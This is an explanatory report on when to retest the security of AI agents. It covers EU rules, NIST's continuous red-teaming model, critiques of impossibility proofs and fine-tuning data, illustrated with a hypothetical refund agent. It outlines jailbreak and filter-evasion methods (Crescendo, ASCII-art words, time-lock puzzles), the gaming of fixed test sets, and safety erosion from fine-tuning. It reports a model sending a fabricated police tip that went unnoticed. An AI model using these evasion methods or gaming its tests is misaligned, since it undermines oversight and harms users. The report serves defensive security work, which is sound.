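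OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the staged approach from research through internal use to customer release. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. It also lets outsiders examine models earlier than before. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the four organisations in the first round of embedded assessments will concentrate on models in training and internal use, with access to checkpoints and training data. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

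### A prototype is not the product

The main objection to testing this early is that a checkpoint or prototype may behave differently from the finished system. John Flynn, who is responsible for security at Google DeepMind, gave an example at a conference covered in ITPro's *There needs to be an order of magnitude more effort* (2025). His team ranks models by how well they resist attacks such as prompt injection, but the rankings don't always match the risks the same models pose inside an application, where they can call functions and attackers can reach them indirectly. Flynn still calls the ranking a good starting point. He gave no figures, so it is hard to say how often the ranking misleads, but the shop should not assume that its top-ranked candidate model will also be the safest once it has a refund tool.

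Further training can also give a model abilities that an earlier checkpoint lacked, so a reassuring result halfway through training may not hold at the end. And a team that tests early may relax. For example, a manager who sees "security test passed" in the project file might not notice that the test was run on a prototype with imitation tools.

Defenders of early testing can answer that these tests should be used to settle design questions, not to certify the product. This seems right, mainly because the shop learns much more from an attack that succeeds than from a prototype that resists every attack. If the prototype pays fraudulent refunds, the shop learns that its design has to stay safe when the model is fooled, and that remains a sensible requirement even if the next model is harder to fool. The results that stay valid longest concern parts that don't depend on the model's behaviour.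 The refund tool's $50 limit, for example, applies whichever model calls the tool, until someone edits the code or the limit.

The shop could therefore record the decision each early test informed and the assumptions behind the test. An early result should count towards the release gate only if the part tested is the same in the finished system. The record of assumptions stays useful after launch. For example, one assumption might be that only employees can write help articles. If somebody proposes adding customers' posts, which would make that assumption false, the shop can see which earlier tests depended on it.

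## The case for retesting when the system changes

The shop can also use its record of assumptions to decide when to test again. Evidence supports a security claim only under certain assumptions. If a change makes one of them false, the shop needs new evidence before relying on that claim again. People who hold the third view want owners to work out in advance which changes would do this, and to retest whenever one happens.

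Each of the shop's four changes undermines a different claim:

| Change | Assumption that no longer holds | Claim that loses its support |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | The live model is the one the testers attacked | At most about 1 percent of fraudulent refund requests succeed |
| Customers' posts join the help articles | Only employees write what the agent retrieves | No outsider can plant instructions in the agent's sources |
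| The refund limit rises to $500 | A successful fraud earns at most $50 | Refund fraud costs more than it earns |
| The agent gains access to e-mail | The agent can only reply in the chat | A fooled agent cannot send data to a third party |

The first claim may still be true, and a retest would help settle whether it is. The shop already knows without testing that it has to drop the other three. It needs new claims to replace them, such as "the agent ignores instructions in customers' posts", and new tests to support those claims.

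This approach can also be cheaper than testing on a fixed schedule. Suppose a system changes 24 times a year and one change in ten affects security. An owner who recognises those that do and tests each before it goes live needs 2.4 tests a year on average, which cost €60,000 at €25,000 a test. Quarterly tests would cost €100,000, and an untested change that affects security would still be live a quarter of the time. But the comparison assumes that the owner recognises every change that matters. If staff overlook one in four, about 0.6 such changes a year go live untested, and without scheduled tests nobody may ever test them. The triggers for a retest should therefore be easy for busy staff to notice.

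### "Substantial modification" in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets those requirements, including cybersecurity. After a "substantial modification", the system counts as new and needs another assessment.

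*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change made after a system goes on the market is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. For example, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, and its HR department then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. CERRE thinks this would probably count as a substantial modification. The retailer would then legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

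These duties do not apply yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A customer-service agent like the shop's would probably not count as high-risk, but the shop can still use the reasoning.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a related law covering products that contain software, offers better questions for security. Its definition of substantial modification closely resembles the one in the AI Act. According to CERRE, the questions in the Commission's draft guidance on software updates are whether an update gives attackers a new way in, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. For each of the shop's four changes, the answer to at least one of these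 questions would be yes. Customers' posts give attackers a new way in, e-mail makes a new attack possible, the higher refund limit raises the impact of fraud, and a new model may change how often fraud succeeds.

### Changes planned in advance

Because a planned change doesn't count as substantial, a provider has a reason to plan broadly. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning in use also don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation.

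It is hard to see how a provider could do this for a large model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that this would require a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that provides such a limit and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. So even a provider that plans to retrain its model every month can't say in advance what the retrained model will do.

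The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way around this for medical software. Its guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which it finalised in December 2024, lets a manufacturer submit future changes for approval together with the device. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results that a new version must achieve;
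- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

If a change fits the plan and the new version achieves those results, the manufacturer can release it without another regulatory submission. The manufacturer still has to test the new version before release, so nobody has to predict how it will behave.

The shop could write a similar plan for model upgrades. It might allow a newer model from the same provider if no more than 6 of the 300 fraudulent requests succeed, and send everything else to a full assessment. If the true success rate is still 1 percent, a limit of 3 would reject the new model about 35 percent of the time by chance alone, while a limit of 6 would reject it about 3 percent of the time. But a limit of 6 would also pass a model with a true rate of 3 percent about one time in five. It helps to choose the limit before anyone has seen the results or promised customers the new model.

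A planned change to one component can still cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's maker retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and its accuracy improves. But the same score now indicates a slightly different level of risk, so the alarm system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though that system hasn't changed. The same can happen with security controls. If the shop sent refunds to a person for approval whenever the model reported low confidence, a new model that reported higher confidence would bypass that check more often. A plan for changing one component should therefore also cover the components that depend on it.

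### Compute and the general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These models have no single intended purpose, so Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the definition of substantial modification doesn't directly apply to them.

On 18 July 2025, the European Commission released guidelines that cover modified AI models, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm). The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

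Few customers will come near that threshold. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts the one-third threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The shop fine-tunes it on 10,000 past conversations of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning takes about 6 × 10¹⁸. That is below the threshold by a factor of more than 500,000, even if the conversations have taught the model to give in to anyone who complains forcefully enough.

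The threshold is a poor guide to when a security test is out of date, though it may work for its legal purpose of deciding who must meet a provider's obligations. Abraham and Bucknall add that it mainly concerns fine-tuning, so it doesn't account for new tools, just as the developers' old compute intervals didn't.

### The triggers in the Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much more detailed. It is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this part would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

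Measure 1.2 of the Code sets out two levels of testing. Developers run lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that they must describe and justify. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (computing power used to produce answers) or affordances (what the model can reach and use, such as tools). Developers must also carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again when later events undermine the reasons for accepting its risks.

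Developers have to prepare for those events in advance. Measure 7.2 requires them to explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This is the same exercise as writing down the shop's assumptions. Under Measure 7.6, they must then update their report if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples:

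- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, or much better methods of evaluation have appeared.

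The last two examples cover changes outside the system, which a list of the owner's changes would miss. A developer might have to reopen its assessment because of an accident with a competitor's model.

Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment before the new version reaches the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Even without such a trigger, developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed.

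The Code covers dangers such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a developer could comply fully with it without testing whether its model pays fraudulent refunds. The shop would have to adapt the triggers to its own claims.

### Security guidance from Britain, ETSI and NIST

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is closer to the shop's situation. It is voluntary and covers AI systems as well as models. Developers must treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of a model and test its security again, though they have to judge for themselves which updates are major. The code also advises them to help the companies that run their systems evaluate changes, for instance by offering early access to a new version. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted the same provisions in its specification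 TS 104 223 later that year.

Under control CM-4 of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, an organisation analyses each change for its effect on security and privacy before making it, which is a smaller task than retesting. For systems where a failure would do more harm, an additional control requires the organisation to check afterwards that the affected safeguards still work. NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general and has been working on versions for AI.

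Briefly reviewing every change seems more reliable than asking people to report only the important ones. At the shop, the person proposing a change could spend five minutes checking the list of claims and assumptions and marking any that the change might affect. The manager who raises the refund limit, for example, would probably see that the assumption "a successful fraud earns at most $50" will no longer be true.

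### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague references to "material" changes with three kinds of trigger, each leading to a different duty. Their proposal is mainly for companies that offer models over the internet.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark results shift beyond a set threshold, refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or a dangerous capability appears for the first time | Evaluate the model fully again |
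| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, tool access or the rules that decide which model answers | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

They call the thresholds illustrative and do not settle how to calibrate them. They expect providers to resist parts of the scheme because it would raise costs and limit their freedom to update systems, but note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and repeating evaluations.

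Component triggers are easy to apply because somebody has to edit a file or switch on a connection to set them off. Capability and drift triggers require measurements, so a provider would have to run a fixed set of tests on each new version to find out whether it must do a full evaluation. This is reasonable if the fixed tests take few resources to run.

For security, though, the component trigger requires too little. When the shop gives its agent access to e-mail, the model's benchmark results and its answers to a fixed set of prompts stay the same. Only the component trigger applies, and it would require just a log entry for what may be the most dangerous change of the year. This isn't really a flaw in the proposal, which is mainly about telling outsiders what has changed. An owner who uses the scheme for security should require a test as well as a log entry for new tools, wider permissions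 and new sources of untrusted text. The owner also needs a trigger for newly discovered attacks, since none of the three covers events outside the system.

### Who decides what is material?

Most of these rules depend on a word such as "material", "major" or "substantial", and reasonable people will apply it differently. CERRE offers four variations on the hiring software:

- The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs instead of entry-level ones.
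- It retrains the software on the past year's applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which significantly affects accuracy.

CERRE doesn't give a firm answer for any of them. The third involves no new code or data, yet it may change who gets an interview. CERRE recommends official lists of changes that do and don't count, with worked examples that engineers can use. It also wants routine updates to be generally exempt, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach, supported or contributed to the paper's series, although CERRE says they aren't responsible for the paper's contents. The concern is still serious for security, because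 if every repair meant weeks of assessment, owners would postpone repairs and leave known holes open.

It can also be unclear when a change has taken effect. Companies often try a new version on a small share of their users first. CERRE finds that the law could treat this trial either as research or as deployment of a modified system. An attacker may be among those users, so the sensible time to retest security is before any outsider can access the new version.

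Numerical thresholds would settle some of these arguments, but developers may tune their systems to the test. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a provider could do well on a known set of prompts while its system changes in other ways. At the shop, someone who knows the 300 fraudulent messages could add a line to the system prompt to handle exactly those. The measured rate would fall from 1 percent to zero, but a fraudster with a slightly different story would succeed as often as before. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts from time to time, or giving qualified outsiders prompts that the provider never sees. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, describes a set of safety tests called AI Luminate that already mixes public and private prompts. Neither measure removes the problem entirely, since a developer can learn something about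 private prompts from repeated scores.

### Many small changes

Even an honest owner with a clear threshold can miss a gradual decline in security. Suppose the shop retests fully whenever the attack success rate rises by more than one percentage point from one version to the next. It edits the system prompt 24 times in a year, and each edit raises the rate by 0.3 points. By the end of the year the rate has risen from 1 percent to 8.2 percent, but no edit has come close to triggering a full retest.

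Comparing each version with the last fully tested one, rather than the one just before it, solves this problem. The fourth edit then brings the total rise to 1.2 points and triggers a retest.

Measurement error makes this more important. At a rate of 1 percent, a test of 300 messages has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the shop couldn't reliably detect a rise of 0.3 points. It might miss the combined effect of four edits too. But the gap from the last fully tested version keeps growing, and by the end of the year the shop would be comparing about 3 successful frauds with about 25. If it compared only neighbouring versions, each difference would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

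The Code of Practice contains a version of this remedy. A developer can reduce some of its duties by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, the reference model must have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The second option is weak because it allows comparison with a model that nobody has assessed under the Code. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates to a high-risk system add up to a substantial change, but warns that this would raise companies' costs.

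Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss how to measure the total change. They score the original and the altered model on several capabilities and add up the absolute differences:

d = Σ |original score − altered score|

Suppose the threshold is 5 points. One update raises a model's score on one capability by 3, and the next raises its score on another by 3. The sum is 6, which exceeds the threshold. A measure that used only the largest single difference would give 3, which is below it. The changes add up this way only if later updates don't reverse earlier ones. If a third update undid the first two, the distance from the tested version would correctly return to zero, because the scores would match again. The study leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

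Total scores can also hide a change. Imagine that 3 of the 300 fraudulent messages succeed against both the tested version and the current one, but that they are three different messages each time. The success rate is the same, although the shop now has three weaknesses that it didn't have before. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called error consistency, which compares the results one by one:

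κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two versions agree on 294 of the 300 messages, or 98 percent, but two unrelated systems that each fail 1 percent of the time would agree on 98.02 percent by chance (0.99² + 0.01²). κ is therefore about −0.01, so the old version's failures barely help predict where the new one will fail. If the same three messages had succeeded both times, κ would be 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability scores for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new model, but they recommend comparing individual answers for narrower changes. A security team will often care about narrow changes, because an attacker needs only one message that works.

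Comparing the system with the version that last had a full test also helps catch changes that are dangerous mainly in combination, such as adding customers' posts and e-mail. Even if the shop added them six months apart, a reviewer would see both in a list of everything that has changed since that test. To make this list, the shop must keep the test's results and settings and a record of every change since. An owner who launched without a full test has nothing to compare against and should start by running one.

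## The case for continuous testing and monitoring

Attackers may have learned new techniques since the shop's last full test, and a list of the shop's own changes won't include them. At the $50 limit, refund fraud loses money for the attacker as long as only one request in 100 succeeds. Suppose somebody then posts a new way of phrasing the request that works one time in 10. The attacker's average gain rises from $0.50 to $5 per attempt, just as if the shop had raised the limit to $500. But nobody at the shop has edited a file or approved anything, so no trigger based on the shop's own changes would start a retest.

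An owner can add outside events to the list of triggers, as the EU's Code of Practice does. This helps with published attacks, but not with "zero-day" exploits, which only the people who found them know about. The shop might first learn of one from its own refund log. According to NIST, finding a zero-day exploit in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a nation state, whereas human language gives attackers practically unlimited ways to hide their intentions. NIST also warns that once someone exploits a weakness in one company's system, others soon suffer the same attack.

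People who hold the fourth view therefore want testing to continue even when nothing has changed.

### Attacks that need no change in the target

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) describes several families of attack that exploit the ambiguity of language. In one, called Crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless questions, then builds on the model's own replies to ask for slightly more each time. In another, the attacker draws the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters and explains how to read it, so a filter that looks for the word misses it. Other attackers wrap the request in a poem, a role-play or extreme politeness. A tester who didn't know these methods could have found no problems in a system that was vulnerable to them.

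Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, also cites a large public competition in 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The results are too old to describe today's agents, but they show how much a large group of motivated people can find. More recently, CybersecAsia reported that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch.

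### NIST's three-part model

In June 2026 NIST recommended that owners stop treating security as something they finish before launch. Its model has three parts:

- Red teams search constantly for prompts that work, so that they find them before attackers do.
- Developers keep updating the defences against whatever the red teams find.
- The organisation prepares to limit damage and recover quickly, on the assumption that some attack will eventually succeed.

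The aim is to make new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. A simple model shows how the parts work together. Let C be the cost of finding an exploit, m the number of shops where it works, r the number of successful frauds per shop before the shop blocks it, and g the gain from each fraud. The attack pays if

m × r × g > C

Suppose the exploit costs $2,000 to find and brings in ten refunds of $50 at each shop. One shop yields $500, so a fraudster with a single target wouldn't bother. If 20 shops rent the same model and share the weakness, the exploit yields $10,000. A shop's safety therefore depends partly on how many other companies have built similar agents.

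Red teaming raises C, the cost of finding an exploit, because it removes the ones that are easiest to find. Quick updates lower r, and they also lower m if companies warn each other. Limits on damage lower g. In this example, halving both r and g still leaves the fraudster $2,500, so the attack is profitable until red teaming also raises C above that amount.

Recent US government guidance on highly capable agents similarly aims to limit damage. It advises operators to give an agent only the access it needs and to build ways of stopping it quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

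### What Vassilev proved

NIST presents its model as the practical consequence of a mathematical proof. The proof starts with a policy, Π, that defines which prompts a system should refuse. Vassilev calls the set of these prompts Γ. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because adding a sentence about the weather and then "ignore this" to the front of any blocked prompt makes a longer one that the policy should also block.

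Next comes a checker, C(T, p), which returns 1 if p is a valid proof of a true statement T. Vassilev treats all guardrails, such as filters, classifiers and monitoring, as checkers. His theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T about the blocked prompts for which

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

In other words, the statement is true but the checker will never accept a proof of it.

To find such a statement, choose a number n and a blocked prompt x, and let T be "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, T is true for infinitely many of them.

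A program can go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the short ones, and print the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T. Most of this program, including the checker, stays the same whatever n is. Only n takes more space as it grows, and it needs just log₂ n bits. If the fixed part takes 100,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program is about 100,020 bits long.

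If the program prints some x, then a program of about 100,020 bits outputs x, even though the checker has just accepted a proof that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. A checker that accepts only true statements can't accept that proof, so the program must search forever. There is therefore no proof of T that the checker would accept for any blocked prompt, even though T is true for infinitely many of them.

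The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published this form of argument in 1974. It is a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

### Does it follow that every guardrail can fail?

Vassilev concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. Help Net Security repeats this in its headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The conclusion is probably right about today's chatbots, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

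The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter never has to prove anything about that. If the shop's filter blocks every message containing the word "refund", it blocks infinitely many messages, even though for a large enough n no checker can prove T about any of them. Every prompt in the proof comes from the blocked set, so the proof never produces a prompt that gets through.

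The theorem alone doesn't imply that attackers can evade a filter. A filter that blocks every message has an infinite blocked set, so the theorem applies to it, yet nobody can evade it.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), inspired by Vassilev's paper, has a similar gap. Hasan proves that, for large n, no fixed system can prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy, and the shortest program that outputs x is longer than n bits". But Chaitin's argument already shows that the second half is unprovable, and the first half may be easy to prove. For example, a program can check that a refund is no higher than $50 by comparing two numbers, however long and strange the customer's message was.

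Vassilev also offers a version of the proof for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of its two cases, T is false for every blocked prompt, so that case gives no example of a truth that can't be proved. And if there are only finitely many prompts, a table with the right answer for each would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build that table because, as Vassilev says, the Earth doesn't have the resources to test every string that fits into a modern model's input. This is a good practical reason to expect gaps in a filter, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

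To get from the theorem to NIST's advice, one has to assume several more things:

- The system must let useful messages through.
- No filter that the owner can afford separates harmful messages from useful ones perfectly.
- The model will do something harmful when it receives a message that the filter wrongly let through.
- Attackers can find such messages at a price worth paying.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) state assumptions of this kind explicitly in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* and prove that a filter can be evaded. They assume that the filter accepts innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out blocking everything, and that it runs much faster than the model. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are coded messages that take little computing to create but a set amount to open. The attacker hides a harmful instruction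 inside one. The model has time to open it, but the filter doesn't and can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

This result covers only some models, including one that Ball and colleagues constructed and whose behavior they admit may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses that look contrived have led to real thefts, such as the loss of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. Their result applies to filters that judge prompts and answers from outside the model, not to a limit in the shop's refund tool.

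The extra assumptions seem reasonable for an agent that talks to the public. The best support for NIST's advice is therefore the record of successful attacks, and the proof serves as an analogy. The theorem also doesn't set a testing interval, since it holds whether the owner tests every hour or every ten years. To choose an interval, the shop has to estimate how quickly attackers find and share new methods, and how much it could lose before anyone notices an attack.

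### Four activities called "continuous"

"Continuous testing" sounds like running every test all the time, which hardly anyone could afford. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, separates four activities instead:

| Activity | When it happens | What the owner can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | When evidence or a permission to operate reaches its end date | Whether the evidence and the permission are still current |
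| Monitoring | From continuously to monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a measured value has crossed a limit set in advance |
| Scheduled challenge | From monthly to yearly, depending on the risk | Whether safeguards and monitors still work when someone makes things go wrong on purpose |
| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident, a near miss or a crossed limit | Whether particular evidence still holds |

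When monitoring records no violations, owners can easily assume that a control has been tested and has held. Suppose the shop counts completed refunds above $50 and the count stays at zero for six months. The limit in the refund tool may be working, or perhaps nobody has tried to get past it. To find out, a tester has to send over-limit requests straight to the tool.

Srivastava gives the example of a hypothetical refund agent much like the shop's. Testers force 25 over-limit refund calls, and none goes through. The true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, above the 10 percent the owner had decided to tolerate in a small pilot. After the owner adds an independent check on the server, none of 60 forced calls goes through, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 6 percent.

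The alarms need testing too. The shop could stage a fake fraud and time how long staff take to notice it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the US government advised operators in its October 2026 guidance to have both people and AI systems attack their monitors.

For the most urgent risks, Srivastava suggests a daily automated check, a weekly human review, a monthly retest of safeguards and a permission to operate that lasts at most 90 days. For the least urgent, the automated check is monthly and the rest is yearly. He calls these figures illustrative, and nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions. R-BED also leaves security testing to specialists, so an owner who adopts it must still arrange the open-ended search for new attacks that comes first in NIST's model.

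### Conclusions with an end date

The same reasoning applies to reports by outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that each certificate state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company offers the model. If one of these changes materially, the auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they have reviewed it. A certificate could also expire after a fixed period.

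How often auditors check something would depend on how fast it changes. They would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and leave the behaviour and settings of the live service to automated monitoring.

The shop could add an expiry date to each claim in its record of assumptions. Once a claim expired, the sales team could not send it to business partners until someone had retested it.

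The end date matters because some assumptions fail without anyone at the company noticing, such as the assumption that no attacker has a better method than those the testers tried. That assumption doesn't appear in any settings file, so its failure can't trigger an automatic downgrade. The company needs either a time limit or a red team that finds the better method first.

Brundage and colleagues point to precedents in information security and aviation, where organisations must keep meeting the conditions of their certificates. They also acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often than other regulated products and that experts haven't agreed on what should trigger a new certification. Automatic downgrading is part of a level of auditing that they considered unworkable in January 2026 and thought might become possible in early 2027 at the earliest. Several of them work for organisations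 that assess AI systems and might gain business from the proposal.

### Cost and false alarms

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a limited audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that an audit with continuous access costs several million dollars a year. The shop would spend only about $2,200 a year to send the 300 fraudulent messages every day, if each test conversation costs 2 cents.

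Human testers are the expensive part of continuous testing. An average test takes 13 working days and costs €25,000, so at that rate two days of testing a month would cost about €46,000 a year. For about the cost of a single annual test, the shop could instead spread the 13 days over the year, roughly one a month, and testers could try newly published attacks within weeks. But a day is too short for the multi-step attacks that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, so an owner with a riskier agent would still want an occasional long test.

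When the budget can't cover every check, Srivastava would fund checks on the most serious risks first and keep a share for random checks. The owner would also list the unfunded checks, so that nobody lowers their priority just to make the plan fit. Listing them seems wise, because a risk that nobody monitors triggers no alarms and can look safe for years.

False alarms also cost money, and staff who see too many of them stop looking closely. Srivastava's rule is that a signal nobody reviews doesn't count as monitoring. A team with time to examine 20 alarms a day should set its system to raise about that many at most, or hire more people.

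### Suites that repeat old attacks

Much of what companies call continuous testing consists of automated test suites. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that updates to a model, prompt or agent should automatically trigger a predefined set of test attacks. This is an easy way to catch regressions, but the tests run after a change rather than continuously, and they use only known attacks.

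Rerunning the same 300 messages on an unchanged system mostly gives a more precise estimate of the same success rate. It can't show that a new phrasing works one time in 10. In NVISO's story, the chatbot passed such a suite and then leaked its system prompt, which fits this pattern.

The daily run is still useful because it may catch a change the provider has made to the model without telling anyone. Beyond that, the shop should judge its programme by how many new attacks testers try each month and how quickly they add the successful ones to the suite. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want standard and largely automated audits, consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding new weaknesses.

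### Alarms that come too late

Monitoring also has a limit that more spending can't remove. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a gatekeeper that must decide which AI-written programs may run. If the rule is "never perform this action", watching a program will eventually catch any violation, but it can't clear the program for good, because the next step might be the forbidden one. This is a worst-case result about programs with no time limit, and Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that real agents fail. For the shop, it means that six months without a violation are only weak evidence that the seventh will be free of them too.

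Real monitors miss violations as well. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 said ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture prompt injection or unauthorised actions by agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recalls that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. If the shop paid ten fraudulent $50 refunds a day, it would lose $500 if it noticed after one day and $36,000 if it noticed after 72. If each refund were at the $500 limit, the 72-day loss would be $360,000.

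After detecting a failure, the system's owner must still act in time and contain it. In one of Srivastava's hypothetical examples, at the optimistic end of the range, the owner detects 90 percent of failures, acts in time on 80 percent of those, and contains 80 percent of the ones acted on. The owner therefore contains about 58 percent of all failures, and about 42 percent escape.

How much this matters depends on whether the shop can undo the harm. It can absorb a few bad refunds, but it can't recall an e-mail containing a stranger's order history. When the harm can't be undone, the safeguard has to work before the agent acts. For example, the mail software could let the agent write only to the address on the customer's own account. Monitoring then becomes more useful, because the shop can count the messages that the software blocked. A sudden rise in that number would be a warning that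 someone had found a way to fool the agent, before any customer's data had leaked.

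## How much ordinary changes alter security

Retesting after every change is worth the money only if changes often affect security. If they rarely do, one deep test a year is a better use of the money. Researchers have tested this by attacking the same model before and after a change, or by attacking two versions side by side. Some changes had no measurable effect, while others raised the attack success rate by almost 70 percentage points.

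Most of these experiments count how often a model obeys a harmful request that it should refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. The shop worries more about refunds and customers' addresses. A model that has become worse at refusing harmful requests won't necessarily pay more fraudulent refunds, but the shop has no reason to assume that its protections still work after the change.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

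A company that fine-tunes a model on its own conversations usually wants a better tone or better answers and isn't thinking about refusals. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for rented models, describes a 2023 experiment in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 malicious examples for less than $0.20. The model then obeyed harmful requests. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety.

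GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, but in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in two later models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and sent them the same harmful requests before and after. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the model, while LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources, leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

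| Fine-tuning | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Full fine-tuning ruined the refusals in 25 updates, using 100 examples in batches of 20 and five passes over the data. Choosing the data more carefully didn't solve the problem. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose effect on Llama least resembled that of harmful training data, 53 percent of attacks still succeeded.

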